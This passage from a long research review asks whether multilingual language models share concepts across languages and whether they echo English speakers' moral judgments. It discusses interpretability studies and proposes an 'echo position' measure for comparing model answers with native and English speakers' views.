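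Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote by adding steering vectors to their states. They computed each topic's vector by subtracting a model's states for other sentences from its states for sentences on that topic. For example, subtracting the states for "hate" from those for "love" gives a vector that makes text more loving. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in French or Dutch. The team argues that vectors from every language would work equally well if the concepts were equally shared.

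This is better evidence than the lens alone, because it shows that English-derived states affect the output. But English vectors could also work best because they are less noisy. A model trained mostly on English has probably learned clearer distinctions in English, so ten English sentences about animals may give a cleaner average than ten Dutch ones, even if both represent the same concept. Other results in the paper suggest a good deal of sharing. The vectors for a topic were fairly similar across languages, and when the team blended the states for the same capital-city question asked in two languages, the models still answered about as accurately.

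Anthropic reached the shared-concepts view with a different method, circuit tracing. This method breaks a model's activity into features, which are patterns that researchers can often label with an idea, and follows how they influence one another. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

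Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and can introduce artefacts. The result is also limited as evidence about ethical concepts, because "small" has much the same opposite everywhere. A model could fully share that concept across languages, and this wouldn't show whether it also shares concepts on which speakers disagree.

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons shared between languages in 20 open models, using six languages, including Swahili and Thai. The researchers counted a neuron (here, one row or column of a parameter matrix) as relevant to a language if removing it clearly changed the model's output on text in that language. They called neurons relevant to all six languages "shared" and the other relevant neurons "exclusive".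 Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Removing either group badly damaged the models, while removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

Newer models had more shared neurons relative to exclusive ones. The shared neurons also mattered more, which Chen and colleagues measured by the rise in perplexity per neuron removed. Within a series of models of similar size, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons correlated at 0.92 on average with scores on multilingual tests. But some of these series have only three models, and a correlation that high can easily arise by chance with three data points. The label "exclusive" is also misleading, because it includes neurons that matter in five of the six languages.

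A more basic problem is that a shared neuron can still carry English content. Suppose a model learns from English text that harm is mainly injury to an individual, and then uses the same neurons for the corresponding words in Swahili and Thai. Chen and colleagues' method would correctly count those neurons as shared, even though the model would be applying an English concept to the Swahili and Thai words.

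The two groups of researchers therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that languages share middle-layer states, and Wendler and colleagues accept that these states lie closer to English words. It is still unclear whether this closeness affects only which word the lens outputs or also what the model associates with the concept. Tests that use the opposite of "small" or the capital of Canada can't settle this.

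### How the training mix changes the result

If the middle layers appear English only because of the training data, a different mix of languages should change the word that the lens picks. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of about the same size on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Llama 3.1 translated from English into Chinese, English dominated until the last layers. Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a more balanced mix, still gave English the highest probability but also activated several other languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

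The third model, Chinese-LLaMA-2, is the most informative because its developers made it by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on Chinese text. Chinese dominated most of its layers during the same task, so more Chinese training can change which language the lens detects in a model that started out mostly English. But the developers also added 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which greatly increased the number of Chinese words the lens could output. The study doesn't show how much of the change came from the larger vocabulary and how much from what the model learned.

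In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share of the text between 20% and 90%. All the models used tokenizers built from equal amounts of each language. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of a model's layers from a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic's circuit tracing uses cross-layer transcoders for much the same purpose.

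For each feature, the team calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

multilingual score = −Σ *pₗ* log *pₗ* / log 5

Here *pₗ* is the share of the feature's activity that occurred in language *l*, measured over equal amounts of text from each language. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

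In the models with 12 layers, the score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, regardless of how much of the training data was English. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern, so English is not necessary for languages to share features in the middle layers. English did have some influence on what the languages shared, because the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased.

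The model trained without English could still have learned from text translated from English. Some of the study's web text came from FineWeb2, which nobody has cleared of translated pages, so the French and Arabic data probably included translations of English articles. Some of the content of the model's shared states could therefore have come from people writing in English, even though the model was not trained on English sentences.

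Harrasse and colleagues also trained models on short stories translated from English into the other four languages, so nearly all the non-English text was translated. These models showed no rise and fall, which the team attributes to the models having only four layers. A 12-layer model trained on the same stories would have been a useful comparison with the models trained on web text.

### An English word need not have English content

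*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to two models, with very different results. In Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55, whatever the language of the prompt. In Bloom-7.1B, an older multilingual model, the probability of English stayed below 10% for prompts in a single language. Yet in both models, the middle states for an English question and its translation were very similar. On a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction, the similarity in Qwen was close to 0.99 for Spanish and French and just under 0.9 for Hindi, and in Bloom it was between 0.97 and 0.99. Whether the lens shows English words therefore seems to depend on something other than how similar the states are across languages.

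The invented flower model suggests why. The output matrix scores every token, and the token with the highest score gets the most probability, even if no word expresses the state well. A state for an idea that only Indonesian speakers have could produce an English word if English words had stronger rows in the matrix. Conversely, a state that produces an Indonesian word could contain associations learned from translated American advice articles.

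Suppose a model reads a sentence in which someone shouts the Indonesian insult *anjing* ("dog") at a neighbour, and the lens shows "dog". The model may be missing the insult, or it may represent it in a part of the state that the output matrix filters out. To find out which, one would have to check whether the state resembles those for other Indonesian insults or those for sentences about pets.

An observation by Harrasse and colleagues suggests that shared layers can hold associations from a particular language. In the model with 20% English, some features linked the Arabic *qalb* ("heart") to an older sense of the word, "change" or "transformation", which the English "heart" lacks. The link may partly reflect spelling, since the tokenizer often split Arabic words into fragments that unrelated words could share.

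The language a model answers in is also a poor guide to its concepts. Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen multiple-choice questions in one language with instructions in English, and only 8% of its answers came back in the language of the question. After they fine-tuned just the last two layers, the share rose above 99%, but the model's middle-layer states were about as similar across languages as before. A developer could therefore make a chatbot answer reliably in Hindi without changing its concept of harm.

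### Does translated text cause the sharing?

Developers sometimes add translated sentence pairs to pretraining data because the pairs might help a model connect two languages. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested this in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*.

Four models with 1.4 billion parameters were each trained on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text, depending on the model. Each pair put an English sentence and its Finnish translation close together, for example in an instruction to translate one into the other, so the model could use the first sentence while predicting the second.

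All four models developed overlapping representations of English and Finnish in their middle layers. In each one, the correlation between the internal states for a sentence and its translation peaked at about 0.7, after allowing for differences in orientation between the languages. The correlation was much lower in the untrained model. The table gives some of the other results.

| | 0% pairs | 1% | 2% | 5% |
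|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons strongly specific to Finnish | 496 | 423 | 398 | 437 |
| Neurons strongly specific to English | 317 | 274 | 243 | 279 |
| Neurons with little or no preference | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Coherence when forced into Finnish (1–4) | 2.32 | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| Coherence when continuing a Finnish story (1–4) | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.03 |

The first two rows count neurons whose activity predicted the language of a sentence with an average precision of at least 0.9. For the fourth row, the researchers added a vector that made the models continue English stories in Finnish, and another language model judged whether the continuation fitted the story. The model with 5% pairs did slightly better, but it also did better on ordinary Finnish stories, so it may just have been slightly better at writing.

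The model trained without pairs had somewhat more language-specific neurons, although the number did not fall steadily as pairs increased. On the forced-Finnish test, the model with the most pairs seemed to align the languages slightly faster during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps. By the end of training, the differences were small enough that chance could explain them, since there was only one model for each percentage of pairs.

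One of the team's measures was unreliable. The similarity between the states of a Finnish sentence and its English translation rose sharply in the middle layers, but so did the similarity between random Finnish and English sentences, because all the states had moved into a small region where any two were similar. Tamo and colleagues do not report a comparison with random sentences, so the high similarities in Qwen and Bloom may partly have the same cause.

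The Finnish experiment can't rule out that translated text matters for sharing, because even the model with 0% pairs was trained on text from the translation corpus. To keep the subject matter comparable, Leino and Tiedemann took 5% of every model's training text, or 10 billion tokens, from the same collection of sentence pairs. In the 0% model's training data, these sentences presumably appeared without their translations next to them. If half of those tokens were Finnish, they made up an eighth of all the Finnish in that model's training data.

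The rest of its Finnish came from FineWeb2, which the team filtered for quality but not for translations. They acknowledge that this web text may contain parallel data. If a tenth of it were translated, it would add about 3.5 billion translated tokens, while the model with 1% pairs was trained on only about 1 billion Finnish tokens in pairs.

The experiment therefore tests the effect of putting translations next to each other, and shows that including up to 5% of such pairs makes little difference. It does not test the effect of translated text itself, because every model was trained on some. Two explanations fit the results. A small amount of translation scattered through the web might be enough to connect two languages, in which case adding more would change nothing. Or the languages might connect because texts in both describe the same world, and translations might be irrelevant.

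A translated web page and its English original normally appear as separate documents, often far apart in the training data. The 0% model shows that languages can align without translation pairs in the same passage, but not what happens when a corpus has no translations at all. Researchers who remove translated text should therefore measure alignment in the models trained with and without it, in case the removal also weakened cross-lingual transfer.

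### Models that have never shared a corpus

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, separated the languages more thoroughly. They used Goldfish, a family of small models that each learn a single language, and compared nine of them in all 36 pairs. An English Goldfish model and a German one share no parameters, vocabulary or training text.

The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language. They then scored each pair of models on how well similarities between sentences in one model matched those in the other. This score averaged 0.78 across the 36 pairs, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched. For the English and Swahili models, it was 0.82 in the middle layer, compared with 0.24 after shuffling. The match improved with more training data and more similar syntax.

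Two separately trained models have differently oriented internal coordinates, just as two maps of the same town can have different sides at the top, so Zhou and colleagues looked for the single rotation that best turned one model's states into the other's. After the rotation, the nearest state in the second model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

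They then tested whether the second model could use the rotated states. For example, the English model might read a sentence about the capital of France while the German model reads one about the capital of Italy. The researchers would rotate the English model's states at "France" and substitute them for the German model's states at *Italien*. If the transfer worked, "Paris" should become more probable as the German model's answer. This happened in 85% of cases for German, and in 66% to 85% across five languages. Random states would raise the probability about half the time. When each model received its own state for the other country, with no rotation, the rate was 76% to 98%.

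The paper calls this flipping the model's prediction, but it counts any increase in the probability of the new capital, even if the old one remains more probable. The researchers also chose each language's starting layer partly because it gave good results in this test. Still, a rotation fitted on whole sentences worked on a different task, so the two models must organise facts about countries in similar ways.

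Two languages can therefore develop similar structures without joint training. The result also weakens the idea that sharing in multilingual models must come from English text in the same corpus. It does not rule out translated text as a source, because the researchers checked the training data only for English. They found at most 0.1% in the nine main corpora. Their check would miss a German article translated from English, because the article is in German. The Swahili model may well have been trained on translated scripture and the English model on the English Bible. If so, much of their training data had the same content in different languages.

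Researchers could extend the study without training large models. The Goldfish models trained on 1,000 megabytes of text have 125 million parameters, so they could train several versions of the German one, some on ordinary web text and some on text known to have been written originally in German. If the second group matched the English model as well as the first, translated text would not be necessary for the alignment. A weaker match would suggest that translated text contributes to it, provided that the corpora covered similar subjects.

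### Moral differences in aligned models

Even a model with excellent alignment between languages could have different moral concepts in each. The tests measure whether the model's representation of a sentence about a volcano is closer to that of its translation than to those of sentences about elections or football. A model can pass them and still treat refusing food from a host as wrong in one language but not in another.

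The best rotation Zhou and colleagues found reduced the average squared error between states from 2.26 to 0.69, which was enough to identify most translations but far from an exact match. Some of the remaining difference is presumably noise, and some reflects grammar. Part of it could come from words whose use differs between languages. Nobody has checked whether moral words fit worse than words for tools or animals, which would be an easy first test.

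Researchers could test the content of a model's concepts directly by comparing them with people's judgments. Suppose they describe 40 acts, such as gossiping about a neighbour or contradicting a parent, and ask Indonesian speakers and English speakers to rate how morally similar pairs of acts are. They then run the Indonesian descriptions through a model and calculate how similar its internal states are for the same pairs in each layer. If these similarities correlate at 0.30 with the Indonesian speakers' ratings and at 0.50 with the English speakers' ratings, the model's arrangement of the acts is closer to the English one. Each act needs several wordings, or the model may group acts only because their descriptions share vocabulary. The researchers also need to measure how well raters within each group agree, because noisy ratings would lower a correlation for reasons unrelated to the model.

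A similar arrangement does not prove that the model uses it to answer questions. Patching, as in the test with capitals, can check this, and may not need a rotation within a single multilingual model. Researchers could ask in Indonesian whether an act is wrong, and replace the model's internal state at the description of the act with the state from the English description. If both states have the same moral content, the answer should barely change. If the model becomes more likely to answer as English speakers do, the Indonesian state contained something different. As a control, researchers could patch in the state from another Indonesian wording to measure how much patching itself changes the answer.

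If patching changes nothing, the model may have one shared concept, but this test doesn't show which language's speakers it matches. The comparison with people's ratings is still necessary, as is a direct comparison of the model's answers with people's answers. These tests also wouldn't show whether the model refuses a harmful request, because refusal can depend on separate internal representations.

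Neither test shows where a concept came from. For that, researchers would have to run both on the models from the four-corpus experiment.

These methods require access to a model's parameters. The companies behind the strongest commercial chatbots do not publish them, so outsiders can use the methods only on open models, which may have learned from a different mix of languages. To study a closed model, outsiders have to rely on its answers.

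## Testing whose moral judgements a model gives in another language

Anyone who can use a chatbot can compare its moral judgments with people's. To test whether a model gives English speakers' judgments in another language, a study must compare its answers with those of both native speakers of that language and English speakers. Most published studies include only the native speakers, or never compare the model's answers with the English speakers'. They can show that a model disagrees with Arabic speakers, for example, but not that it agrees with English speakers. The most direct comparison so far found a lean towards American views in some languages but not in others.

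### The procedure

Researchers first need to find questions on which Indonesian and English speakers disagree. They might ask a small sample of each group whether it is wrong for a student to correct a teacher in front of the class, or for an adult to put a parent in a care home. They keep the questions with a clear gap, including some on which Indonesian speakers are stricter and some on which English speakers are. Then they put these questions to new, larger samples, because a gap that looks large in a small pilot is often partly due to chance.

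The human answers have to come from people, but respondents in online surveys can now paste in a chatbot's answer. Wu and Piper (*Lessons Without Borders?*, 2026) collected written answers from people in 14 languages and discarded about 12% because they looked too much like AI output. A model can't replace missing respondents either. In a pilot for a benchmark, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, 2026) had Gemini play people from ten countries and checked how often these characters agreed. This is a quick way to find contentious topics, but a simulated Indonesian may already give the answers of English speakers.

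The model then gets every question many times in both languages, with varied wording and the options in different orders. The prompts should not name a country, because telling a model to answer as an Indonesian tests whether it can imitate one, and few users give that instruction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varies the prompt language and the country label separately across ten countries to distinguish their effects, though this is impossible for Nigeria, where the study language is English.

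Comparing the model's answers in English and Indonesian shows whether the language makes any difference. A model that agrees with English speakers in English and with Indonesian speakers in Indonesian is adapting to the language. If it gives the same answers in both languages, comparing them with the answers of both groups of speakers shows whose judgements they match.

### The echo measure

For one question, the measure is the same position as in the four-corpus experiment, with the subtractions reversed:

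position = (native share − model share) / (native share − English share)

As before, a position of 0 means the model matches native speakers, and 1 means it matches English speakers. Suppose 70% of native speakers and 30% of English speakers call an act wrong, and the model calls it wrong in 40% of its answers. Its position is (70 − 40) / (70 − 30) = 0.75, three quarters of the way from native speakers to English speakers.

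The measure becomes unreliable when the human groups nearly agree, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The invented figures below show the effect if the native share comes out four points too low, which can easily happen by chance in a sample of 500.

| | Native speakers | English speakers | Model | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 70% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Large gap, with the error | 66% | 30% | 40% | 0.72 |
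| Small gap | 52% | 50% | 51% | 0.50 |
| Small gap, with the error | 48% | 50% | 51% | 1.50 |

Averaging the positions of many questions doesn't solve this, since one question with a tiny gap can swamp the rest. A better summary gives more weight to questions with larger gaps. With *l*, *e* and *m* again as the native, English and model shares:

pooled position = Σ (*l* − *m*)(*l* − *e*) / Σ (*l* − *e*)²

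A second question with shares of 52%, 50% and 40% has a position of 6. Its plain average with the position in the first row of the table is 3.4. The pooled position for the two questions is (30 × 40 + 12 × 2) / (40² + 2²) = 0.76.

The answers to twenty questions are also rarely independent pieces of evidence. For example, people who condemn contradicting a parent probably tend to condemn contradicting a teacher too. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of models with survey data ignored such correlations. A model could match the average answer to every question while combining answers in ways that hardly any person would.

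### Leaning towards the United States

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, come closest to this procedure. They took topics such as family, work, religion and the environment from two large international surveys. They asked six models, in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English, to imagine how random people would answer, without saying where those people lived. For each model and language, they checked whether the share of imagined people in favour of each topic correlated better with the American survey results or with the local ones.

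Five of the six models gave moral judgements closer to Americans' in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. English views therefore don't dominate in every language. Three of the models are from Google's Gemma 2 series and three are from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so all six are old by now.

Rystrøm and colleagues expected the result to help show whether a model's values came from pretraining or post-training. If they came from pretraining, the model's Danish and Dutch answers should resemble those of Danes and Dutch people. If they came from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should resemble those of Americans. But pretraining on a Dutch corpus full of translated American articles would also produce American answers, so the Dutch result fits both explanations.

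The models' answers were also noisy. They were less consistent across repeats than repeated samples of the human survey data, which correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84. The best match between a model and a population was a correlation of only about 0.4. The populations were also fairly similar, with most pairs of countries in the study correlating at 0.7 to 0.95, which makes it harder to tell which one a model resembles.

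A larger study suggests that these models' picture of America is partly inaccurate. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated each of 15 behaviours, such as kissing and reading a newspaper, in 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings. The predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33, although they did better on kissing and flirting.

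When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. Yet Americans' real ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. A tester who used a model's English answers in place of English speakers' answers would therefore get ratings that resemble the model's predictions for Americans.

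A model that is generally lenient or strict can appear to be giving English speakers' moral judgements. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models rated most topics as more acceptable than people in global surveys did, and that multilingual models captured cultural differences no better than monolingual ones.

### Distance from local speakers

Other studies measure how far a model's moral judgements are from those of local people, but don't check whether they are closer to those of English speakers. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these. A trolley problem is a dilemma in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable accident. The human answers came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected some 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving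 car with failed brakes should spare. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 such dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models.

They calculated how often each model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. Misalignment is the distance between the model's six shares and people's:

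misalignment = √ Σ (*pₘ* − *pₕ*)²

Here *pₘ* is the model's share on one of the six preferences and *pₕ* is people's share. The result is 0 for a perfect match and about 2.45 for the worst possible match. The best-aligned model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It matched English speakers' preferences in English less closely than it matched Chinese speakers' preferences in Chinese, so it had no accurate copy of English speakers' preferences to apply in other languages.

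For most models, misalignment was also unrelated to a language's number of speakers, which the team took as evidence that languages with few resources are not at a disadvantage. But the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hindi has several times as many speakers as Japanese but only about a thirtieth as many documents in HPLT v2.

The misalignment score also doesn't show whether a model has moved towards English speakers' preferences or away from them, so a score of 0.5 in Swahili could mean either. The Moral Machine data include English-speaking countries, so researchers could calculate echo positions from the answers Jin and colleagues already have.

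Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, concluded more explicitly that the four models tested did not apply English norms in every language. Aksoy gave each model the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times in each. Respondents rate 36 statements from 1 to 5, covering six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. The models' scores differed between languages.

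Different scores need not reflect different values, though. In two of the models, MistralNeMo and Llama 3.1, the averages for Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese were lower than those for English, French, Spanish and Russian on all six concerns. Lower scores on every concern look more like a different use of the rating scale than a different morality. Across the models, English also differed little from most of the other languages, as one would expect if English norms had spread. Aksoy compared the models' answers with those of 100 people in each of six languages and found larger gaps in Arabic and Japanese than in English, but doesn't report whether the models' Arabic answers were closer to the English speakers' answers than to the Arabic speakers'.

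Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models with up to 70 billion parameters in six languages. One of their datasets, UniMoral, contains dilemmas that speakers of each language judged, so a model's score in Hindi measures its agreement with Hindi speakers. The average F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The paper that introduced the dataset, *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), also found the models weakest in Arabic and Hindi.

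Farid and colleagues treat the models' higher scores in English as a sign that models rely on shared abstractions instead of local norms. The scores show that the models are best at predicting English speakers' judgments in English, but not that they apply those judgments in Hindi. Disagreement among the people who judged the dilemmas could also explain some of the differences, since no model can score highly where native speakers are evenly split.

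The lead disappeared on another dataset, whose dilemmas and labels came from China. The models agreed with the Chinese labels most when the dilemmas were in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. A model would produce nearly equal scores like these if it made the same judgments in every language or if it was mostly guessing.

### Tracing moral answers to training data

Farid and colleagues also looked for the sources of the moral reasoning in one model, OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They used OLMoTrace, which searches the data for sequences of words that also occur in the model's answers. Only about 3% of the tokens in OLMo 2's English answers matched a source word for word, and the share was similarly low in other languages, so the model was mostly not copying.

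Most of the matching documents were in the same language as the answer. Among documents with a web address, 89% of those matching Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those matching Spanish answers were in Spanish. The shares for Arabic, Hindi and Russian were even higher. For Chinese, Hindi and Russian, most of the documents also came from the corresponding part of the world.

This method could hardly have detected English influence, so its results are weak evidence against it. A search for identical words can't connect an Arabic answer to an English page that contains the same idea, so it misses nearly all cross-lingual transfer. It also counts an Arabic translation of an American advice column as an Arabic document. For Arabic and Spanish, the researchers could not identify the cultural origin of a large share of the documents, and a search for English originals might show how many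 were translations. They also warn that a match doesn't prove a document influenced the judgment.

### The language a model reasons in

A model can judge the same dilemma differently in English and Chinese. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the story in English and supported them when it judged the Chinese translation. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested whether such reversals come from the language a model reads or the language it reasons in. They had nine models judge dilemmas in all four combinations of English and Chinese stories with English and Chinese reasoning.

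The experiment used 847 English dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas adapted from a moral reasoning benchmark. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of people judged to be in the wrong by 7.2 points on average, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5 points. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same.

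On the Reddit dilemmas, however, changing the story language and changing the reasoning language reversed a similar number of individual verdicts in most of the models. The reversals from changing the story language must have cancelled each other out more often than those from changing the reasoning language. An average share can therefore hide much of the effect of language, so testers should also count changed answers.

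The models were generally more lenient in Chinese than in English, but the relative weight they gave to different moral concerns barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the models applied much the same priorities less strictly. The reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts, so length may account for part of the added leniency.

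The experiment can't show an echo, because Reddit users judged only the Reddit posts and Chinese annotators judged only the Chinese ones. It does show that testers need to record which language a model reasons in, since two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to. If a model reasons in English before answering an Indonesian question, that reasoning could produce an echo even if the model had learned Indonesian norms from good native text.

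### Answers that follow the language

The best evidence that models don't express a single English viewpoint in every language comes from their answers to open-ended requests for advice. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small and mid-sized models 20 questions on topics such as health, business and education. The questions mentioned no culture, and the models answered them in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated the answers into English and had another model assign each to one of six cultures. It matched most answers to the culture associated with the original language.

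The models evidently did more than translate one English answer into six languages. But the judge may have relied on details such as the name of a bank or a festival, and advice to save in rupees can still reflect an American view of what children owe their parents. The judge might also have recognized English translated from Hindi rather than Indian ideas, since Koppel and Ordan could usually identify a translation's source language from its function words alone. Removing local names and having people rewrite the answers in their own words would help rule out both explanations.

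Studies of how well models predict survey answers also find that prompting in the local language sometimes helps. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), switching to the native language for 27 countries made many predictions more accurate and some less accurate. In one case, an Arabic prompt moved a model's prediction to 79.2% in favour of security, close to the real distribution in Jordan. Eriksson and colleagues found that local-language prompts in 16 societies modestly improved the average correlation with people's ratings, by 0.04 to 0.12.

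### Does moral content survive translation?

Translated web pages can teach a model English speakers' morals only if some of their moral content survives translation. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Trained annotators had already labelled the English posts for five moral concerns, such as care and authority. Skórski trained classifiers to recognize these concerns in the English posts and in their translations, and compared their AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random post with the label above a random post without it.

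AUROC for detecting care in the Reddit posts was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. The typical gap was 0.01 to 0.02, and the largest was for authority. A program can therefore recognize what kind of moral concern a post raises almost as well after translation. This makes translated text a more plausible source of English moral ideas, although most translated pages on the web come from software that translates less well than Claude.

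The study doesn't show whether Poles would judge the posts as the annotators did, because no Polish speakers labelled them. Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to differences in how Poles express it. But every Polish post was translated from English and kept the original's label, so meaning lost in translation or a classifier that works less well in Polish would explain the gap just as well.

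A classifier can also miss changes that would matter to a reader. One Reddit user asked about "sleeping with" a woman to break up a couple, and the Polish version used a much coarser verb. The post still raises the same moral issue, but a Polish reader might judge its author more harshly.

Wu and Piper asked readers in 14 languages to write the moral of each of 14 short plot summaries. Translation had no measurable effect on how similar their morals were. But morals from different languages were already almost as similar (0.42 on average, where 1 means identical in meaning) as morals from the same language (0.43), so summaries like these would be poor questions for testing whose moral judgements a model gives. The models' morals varied even less across languages than people's did.

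### Questions that began in English

A questionnaire written in the United States covers the acts that its writers considered morally important, and translating it well doesn't add the ones they left out. If Indonesians care about an omitted act, such as refusing food from a host, the questionnaire won't record their judgement of it or the model's.

Aksoy reviews studies which found that the five-part structure of the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire was not consistent across societies, and that its single fairness scale combined two ideas, equal shares for everyone and reward according to contribution. A society might value one and reject the other, and a combined score would hide this. The revised version measures them separately, and its developers tested it in 25 populations.

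Translated wording could also influence the model's answers, as it may on translated benchmarks. A stiffly worded Indonesian question could resemble translated advice articles and draw out what the model learned from them, while a natural question on the same subject might draw out something else. Researchers could check this by writing half of the questions in Indonesian and half in English, translating each half into the other language, and calculating the position separately for each half. An echo that appears only on questions first written in English would be weak evidence about the model's Indonesian judgements in general.

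### One language, several societies

Arabic speakers in Algeria and Saudi Arabia took the same Arabic version of the everyday norms survey and gave different answers. None of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested reproduced this difference, whether the prompts were in English or Arabic. An average of Arabic speakers' answers therefore combines societies that disagree, and it depends on how many people from each are in the sample.

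Such an average can hide an echo or create a false match. Suppose 80% of people in one Arabic-speaking country call an act wrong, compared with 40% in another and 20% of English speakers. With equal samples from the two countries, the average native share is 60%, so a model that answers "wrong" 60% of the time gets a position of 0, a perfect match, even though it matches neither country's share. Against the first country alone, its position is (80 − 60) / (80 − 20) = 0.33.

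Jin and colleagues had human data grouped by country and model data grouped by language. To compare them, they weighted languages by their number of speakers in each country, which works well for Italian and Italy but less well for English. It is safer to report a separate position for each country and to say which English speakers the test used, since Nigerians and Americans may disagree.

### Weak language ability

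A model that understands a language poorly can look as though it has foreign values. In the first example, 70% of native speakers and 30% of English speakers call an act wrong. If a model matches the native speakers' split when it understands the prompt, but misunderstands 40% of the prompts and guesses between two options on those, it says "wrong" in 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62% of its answers. Its position is then 0.2, even though none of the shift comes from English speakers' values.

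Including questions on which English speakers are stricter corrects for a model that is strict about everything, but not for guessing. If the human shares are 30% and 70% instead, the same model says "wrong" 38% of the time, and its position is again 0.2. A model that only guesses has a position of 0.5 on both questions.

Questions on which both groups agree can't show whose judgements the model gives, but they can measure how often it guesses. Suppose 95% of each group condemns an act, and the model does so in 77% of its answers. Random guessing would give 50%, so the share of guesses is (95 − 77) / (95 − 50) = 40%. Half of those guesses are included in the 62%, and removing the guesses gives (62 − 20) / 0.6 = 70%, which is the native speakers' share. This assumes that the model guesses equally often on both kinds of question and picks each option equally often when it guesses.

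Real models do sometimes favour one option. If two answers are equally common, a model that always gives the same one gets a weighted F1 score of 0.33, close to the 0.32 that Farid and colleagues report for Hindi. The low score could therefore reflect a failure to respond to the content of the Hindi questions more than a moral judgement. Aksoy notes that an early test of the same kind, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), had problems with longer sentences and negation, particularly outside English, and a model that overlooks "not" will rate as acceptable what it would otherwise rate as wrong.

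Jain and Chopra found that models gave worse advice in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, so the risk goes beyond multiple-choice tests. A few comprehension questions about each dilemma, such as who lied to whom, would show whether a model had understood it. Refusals also need to be counted separately, because a refusal doesn't match either group's judgement.

### People answering in a foreign language

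People's own judgments can change with the language they use. Li and colleagues cite several studies of this foreign-language effect, including *Your morals depend on language* by Costa and others (2014). Bilingual people often gave more utilitarian answers in a foreign language, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person if it saved more people.

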